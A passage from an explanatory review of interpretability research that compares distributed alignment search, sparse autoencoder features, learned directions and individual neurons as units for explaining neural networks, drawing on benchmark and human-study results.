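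The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that the later heads' choice between the names was most sensitive to. Makelov and colleagues therefore do not reject DAS, but they think it is safer in the residual stream, because every earlier contribution at that word has to pass through the stream, whereas information can bypass an MLP layer.

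### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions and regard them as facts about distributed representations that a good method should find. Their main argument is that removing the disconnected part can also make a genuine direction look false. In the toy network, the direction for neuron 3, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with the remainder moves the output from 1 only to 1.8 instead of 5, so an obviously genuine direction fails the test.

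This calculation depends on a choice of scale. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remainder to length 1, so the swap gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, and neuron 3 passes. But the remainder of the misleading direction v points the same way, so v passes too. With either scaling, the test does not single out the misleading direction in this network. The counterexample is weaker than Wu and colleagues suggest, but they seem right that the test alone cannot establish whether a network uses a direction.

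It is also unclear whether v is misleading in this network. If the axes are v, (0.71, −0.71, 0) and neuron 3, their contributions to the output are x, −x and x. Neuron 3 and v are then equally good candidates, since either can cancel the middle term. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, where a rotation can make v the genuine direction. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. Their argument therefore relies on the architecture to determine which pathways are real, much as the ReLU makes some axes special.

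Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, while their own studies routinely reach far higher swap accuracies, such as around 85% in the language model Alpaca. By that standard, DAS found nothing in the MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three with an effect this size would together change the answer.

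Both points have some merit. A researcher who required high swap accuracy would not have been misled by the MLP direction. But the second experiment by Makelov and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because its swaps often succeeded outright. They found single directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model change a fact, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or swapped the whole layer. Comparing a direction with the whole component that contains it takes little work, and it would have given reason for doubt in both experiments.

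### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS only allows rotations, but some representations are not linear, like the digits that small recurrent networks store by magnitude. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the test becomes uninformative if any reversible map can replace the rotation R. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, there is a map that makes the two agree perfectly.

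The main assumptions are that a layer's activation vector is different for every input and that each possible output can be produced by some activation vector in that layer. An unrestricted map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the two inputs from their vectors and sends each swapped combination to an activation vector that produces the answer the algorithm requires, so the map computes the answer and the network only converts that vector into an output.

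Sutter and colleagues showed that ordinary training can find such maps. On the equality task, the swap accuracy of rotations fell sharply in layer 3, as it had for Geiger and colleagues, but a flexible map was nearly perfect in every layer. On untrained networks, the flexible map's accuracy exceeded 80%. They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on choosing between two names, and a flexible map reached 100% on untrained models of every size. For the largest model, it was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of rotations followed the model's ability much more closely.

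The flexible maps had low swap accuracy when the test sentences used names that were absent from training, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised the names. Testing on new material is therefore an important safeguard, but it may not be a complete one, since the maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names.

Restricting the map to rotations avoids the theorem but assumes that the network represents its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear representations for the names task, because the rotations tracked what the model could do, but say they cannot justify this formally. Even rotations may have learned part of the task, since their swap accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy. A rotation of 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, while a single direction has 767, so a successful swap along one direction is stronger evidence than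 one that needs hundreds of directions.

A causal model can fit a network well without being the only one that does. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for the finding that many algorithms can fit the same network. It therefore helps to test rival causal models, as Geiger and colleagues did with their equality network.

### Benchmarks for recovered variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods on the same tasks. In one of its two tracks, each method converts a layer's activations into features and selects those that should correspond to a variable in a causal model. The benchmark then swaps those features between inputs and checks whether the output changes as the causal model predicts.

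The tasks are choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. A model has to be able to do a task before anyone can study how it does it, so some combinations are not informative. GPT-2 Small gets 92% on the names task but at most 10% on the others, while Llama gets 71% on names and between 79% and 96% on the rest.

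DAS performed best at finding causal variables, and SAE features did no better than individual neurons. The success of DAS is partly expected, since its training objective is almost the same as the test. The SAE result is more surprising, because researchers introduced SAEs to find better units than neurons. SAE features may still be meaningful. They may have done poorly because a variable such as the position of an answer is spread over many features, or because an SAE leaves out some information the model needs.

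MIB's hidden test set for the names task uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data, the condition under which Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps failed. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on MIB, says that methods using non-linear functions during training were substantially better at finding causal variables. Memorised names cannot explain a gain, at least on the names task. But an untrained model would still be a useful control, since the improvement could come from the non-linear map rather than from the way the model represents the variable.

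The 2026 comparison of local regions with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B supports the same conclusion, since subspaces trained for the task outperformed SAE features on all four variables.

Other evaluations test detection and steering separately, and the two can rank methods differently. The vectors that Shafran and colleagues built from groups of neurons steered text better than the features of large public SAEs, but were only about as good at detecting concepts. Their steering test used rating instructions from AxBench, another 2025 benchmark, which they cite among several studies where SAE features often did no better than the alternatives when researchers changed the activations. A method chosen only for its detection score could therefore produce directions with little influence on what the model does.

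## Neurons compared with learned directions

In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, SAE features located causal variables no better than neurons did, so learned directions may not be worth the trouble. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. The 2017 rotation experiment showed that neurons match concepts better than random directions do, but learned directions are a much stronger alternative than random ones.

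### Patterns that people can recognise

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested how easily people recognise what a neuron or a learned direction responds to. The March 2026 version reports three experiments with 481 participants. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction, nine contrasting images, and two new images. The participant had to pick the new image that shared a pattern with the strongly activating ones, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

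The researchers chose 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and paired each neuron with one learned direction. They found this direction by applying CRAFT's factorisation to the layer's activations on the 300 images that activated the neuron most. This gave ten directions, and they kept the one that was most often the strongest.

| Network | Contrasting images | Accuracy with neurons | Accuracy with learned directions |
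|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the first experiment, participants could guess from an image's category without knowing what the pattern was. If the contrasting images all showed monkeys, for example, they could reject the new image with a monkey in it. In the other two experiments, the researchers took the contrasting images from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones. This increased the advantage of learned directions on ResNet50 from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, so guessing by category probably does not explain it. However, the researchers say that the control was only partly successful.

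Learned directions became easier to recognise in deeper layers of both networks, while neurons showed no significant trend. Colin and colleagues also used a gradient-based measure to check how much the directions mattered to the networks' decisions. The directions were about as important as the matching neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more important in VGG16.

The main limitation is that each dictionary describes only one neuron's top images. If a neuron responds to several patterns, dividing its top images into ten patterns and keeping the most common one should produce a clearer set almost automatically. The experiments are good evidence that many neurons combine patterns people can tell apart, but weaker evidence about dictionaries fitted to a whole layer, which the researchers leave to future work.

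The same group later tested the task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) by replacing the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which contain almost no information about the neuron. In the original version of the task, without matched categories, participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The raw accuracies therefore overstate how much people understood, by an amount that differs between networks.

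In the 2026 study, participants instead clicked on the part of a new image where they expected an SAE feature to be active. On a scale where 50 is chance, the six vision transformers scored between 71 and 86. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 had the lowest score, so learned directions can also seem clearer than they are.

### An index of alignment with neurons

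Learned directions helped more on ResNet50 than on VGG16. To explain this, Colin and colleagues measured how closely each direction d follows a single neuron's axis:

H(d) = (√p − |d|₁ / |d|₂) / (√p − 1)

Here p is the number of neurons in the layer, |d|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of d's entries, and |d|₂ is d's length. The index is 1 if a direction has weight on only one neuron and 0 if it has equal weight on all of them. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16.

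For a direction with equal weight on n neurons in a layer of 256, the index is (16 − √n) / 15. An index of 0.40 corresponds to 100 neurons, and 0.45 to about 86. Both networks' directions are therefore spread across many neurons, and the difference between the networks is modest, though statistically clear.

ResNet50 looked clearer than VGG16 when judged by learned directions (85.1% to 81.5%), but the two networks were about equal when judged by neurons (76.2% for ResNet50 and 77.1% for VGG16). An earlier automated comparison that used neurons had put VGG16 ahead. Colin and colleagues attribute this to ResNet50 spreading its patterns over more neurons, which makes it look less clear than it is when neurons are inspected one at a time.

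This is plausible, but two networks are too few to rule out other explanations. ResNet50 leads by only 3.6 points with learned directions, while the chance levels that the later study measured for two networks differed by 6.4 points. Matching the image categories should have reduced this problem but may not have removed it.

Colin and colleagues also take the lower index as a sign that ResNet50 has more superposition. The index alone cannot show this, because it measures how many neurons share a direction, and superposition means that a layer has more directions than neurons. In the earlier example of two neurons rotated by 45 degrees, the sky direction (0.71, 0.71) has an index of 0, even though the layer has only two concepts and no superposition.

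### Describing a whole layer

Neurons can also be an inefficient way to describe a layer. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared the neurons of AlexNet with its principal components. In fc1, the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variance in the activations, while it took the 2,782 highest-variance neurons to account for the same share. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components also reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of high-variance neurons.

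PCA by construction captures at least as much variance as the same number of neurons, but the size of the gap shows that most of the variation in fc1 lies in a small subspace that is not aligned with the neuron axes. An explanation that shows only a few neurons therefore leaves out most of that variation.

Dey and colleagues also ran a study with 22 participants. For each component or neuron, participants saw two visualisations, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and had to choose the one that changed coherently from left to right. On average, they did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer. Doumanoglou and colleagues, however, found that PCA directions matched far fewer labelled concepts than neurons did. Both findings can be true, because images can change smoothly along an axis, for example from wide landscapes to close-ups of animals, without the axis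 standing for any one concept.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) checked whether SAE features in a language model simply matched individual neurons. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation with the feature above 0.3, the level at which a neuron accounts for only 9% of the variance in the feature's activation. Most of the features were therefore not copies of individual neurons.

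A neuron can still be interpretable when its correlation with an SAE feature is low. Suppose a neuron responds equally to 12 landmarks that come up equally often, and an SAE feature responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge. Their correlation is about 0.29, although "landmarks" describes the neuron well. Dictionaries with millions of features are likely to include many features this narrow. A feature in the residual stream can also be the sum of contributions from several neurons, each with a clear meaning.

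### Small circuits of neurons

Some of the best evidence for neurons comes from work on circuits, which are sets of units that together produce a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier studies compared SAE features with the wrong neurons. An MLP block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, multiplies the resulting values by a matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream. Earlier circuit studies used the coordinates of this product, although nothing in the architecture favours those axes over others. Arora and colleagues used the values before the multiplication, where the neuron axes are special because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

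They first studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The measure m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form. To test a circuit, the researchers kept its units and replaced all other units of the same kind with their average values. They then ran the reverse test, replacing only the circuit:

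faithfulness = (m with only the circuit kept − m₀) / (m of the whole model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit replaced − m₀) / (m of the whole model − m₀)

Here m₀ is the result when every unit has its average value. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and m₀ is 1. If m is 4.6 with only the circuit kept and 1.4 with only the circuit replaced, the faithfulness is 0.9 and the completeness is 0.1.

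To choose the units for a circuit, the researchers estimated each unit's contribution to m and kept the largest. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. They also used a newer method, RelP, which replaces every nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the given input. RelP needs only one backward pass, and the researchers expected it to be less noisy.

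Both changes helped. Using the values before the multiplication made circuits about 100 times smaller than using the block's outputs. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. RelP closed this gap, and about 200 of the roughly 460,000 such neurons that Llama 3.1 8B has for each token gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness.

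Part of the earlier advantage of SAE features in circuits therefore came from the choice of layer and a weaker way of selecting neurons. But 200 neurons are still a lot for a choice between singular and plural. The test also does not show that each neuron has one meaning, because the result would be the same if every neuron in the circuit also responded to unrelated things in other sentences.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues examined what the neurons mean. The task was to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which a model can do by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. They sorted 23 of these, which had particularly meaningful automatic descriptions, into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier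 work that used a learned dictionary on a different model had found the same groups.

The researchers then multiplied the neuron values in each group by a chosen factor. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's name. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Only changing the "state" group left the top answer the same. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

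This is strong evidence that some neurons correspond to recognisable steps in a computation. It is much weaker evidence that a whole circuit is readable, because the 23 neurons make up only 9% of the circuit and the researchers chose them for their clear descriptions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue more broadly that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. To test sparsity, they kept only the most active neurons on each token and set the others to zero. They used one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised the model's average error by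 only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same limit. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about 20 times as many neurons per token. So larger models are sparser in proportion, but anyone who wants to read the neurons behind a prediction has more of them to read.

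### The cat-and-car neuron

The two sides disagree most clearly about a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used it as an example of polysemanticity when arguing that neurons are not natural units for human understanding. On this view, the network ran short of neurons and stored two unrelated concepts in one. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) seemed to support this view by reporting that SAEs could split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into more specific features.

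In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers misread such neurons. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata concluded that the neuron detects a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. If so, the neuron has a single meaning even though both cat faces and car fronts activate it.

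A small example shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose neuron 1 is the disputed neuron, neuron 2 detects fur and neuron 3 detects metal. A cat face gives the activation vector (1, 1, 0) and a car front gives (1, 0, 1) under either theory. The theories differ only on less usual images:

| Image | Neuron 1 if it detects V shapes | Neuron 1 if it stores "cat" and "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 1 |
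| Car front | 1 | 1 |
| V shape with no cat or car | 1 | 0 |
| Cat face with the V shape edited out | 0 | 1 |

Training an SAE on ordinary cats and cars could not show which theory is right. As in the earlier example of coloured shapes, the sparsity penalty would favour one feature for each combination, here "cat" and "car". Both features would have weight on neuron 1, so the neuron would look like a mixture of two concepts even if it detected only V. An SAE's ability to split a neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron lacked a single meaning.

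The blog post *what are polysemantic neurons* describes a better test. If the neuron detected something general, such as sleekness, images generated to activate it strongly should also include snakes or ferrets. According to the post, researchers ran such experiments and found only cats and cars. This is evidence against a broad concept like sleekness, but weaker evidence against a V shape, since images that activate a neuron very strongly might show the shape in its most familiar settings. Plain V shapes and edited cat faces would test Cammarata's reading more directly.

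Cammarata extends the argument to all of InceptionV1. The last layer originally seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture and says weak tools for inspecting neurons made the problem worse. After architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that training choices can greatly change how well neurons match concepts. But judging neurons by inspection is an easier test than the one Colin and colleagues used, in which people had to recognise the pattern in new images.

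The essay also claims that, in language models, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's value, and in these models the two sides can have different meanings. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts an older, much less favorable result, in which GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. That figure depends partly on GPT-4's skill at explaining, so better tools might account for some of the difference.

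Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and it drew sharp criticism. The news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton could be right even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, because understanding a model also requires knowing how a huge number of neurons work together.

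### Layer, purpose and vocabulary

Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides study different layers. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's value, to the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, the output vectors of a single MLP layer form a dictionary with four times as many directions as the stream has dimensions, so concepts could be superposed in the stream even if every neuron writing to it had one clear meaning. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs describe the stream, while Arora and colleagues' circuits consist of MLP neurons, so both groups can be right.

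Colin and colleagues' results are harder for defenders of neurons to dismiss on these grounds. The researchers recorded the neurons just after a ReLU, where the architecture favours the neuron axes, and people still found the learned directions clearer.

The comparison also depends on whether one judges a neuron by what activates it or by its effect on the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, since the program is called John the Ripper. An existing automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about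 1% of the time or less.

This is a good reason to look at outputs, but inputs still matter. Predicting when a neuron will be active requires a description of both situations.

The sides also have different aims. Colin and colleagues want parts that a person can recognise, while Arora and colleagues want a short causal account of a behaviour. Counting units does not show which account is shorter, because a direction found by distributed alignment search counts as one unit even if it has weight on hundreds of neurons, and an SAE feature counts as one even though computing it requires a separate network. Neurons have an advantage when nothing may be left out, because the full set of neurons has no reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which could leave up to 35% unexplained.

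For safety research, rare cases may matter more than a neuron's main function. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a neuron for Colorado with a rare second use for tornadoes. The label "Colorado" alone would be right almost all the time but wrong in the cases nobody had thought to check. Learned directions can have the same problem, as with the SAE feature for words starting with S that was inactive on "short".

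The last disagreement is about whether a pattern without an ordinary name counts as a concept. If a concept is just a set of examples, as Zhang and colleagues define it, a neuron is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. This is a useful way to think about the cat-and-car neuron. But if any set of inputs counts, every neuron has exactly one concept by definition, and calling it "clean" is uninformative. A reasonable requirement is that a short description predict how the neuron responds to new kinds of input. "V shape" would meet this requirement if it correctly predicted the response to V shapes that are neither cats nor cars, in which case "cat face or car front" would fail.

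Even a readable neuron may not match the concept someone asks about. In the three-neuron example, the neurons clearly represent "V shape", "fur" and "metal", but none represents "cat", so measuring how much "cat" contributed to a decision requires a combination of neurons. The V-shape neuron might be more useful for explaining why the network mistook a car for a cat.
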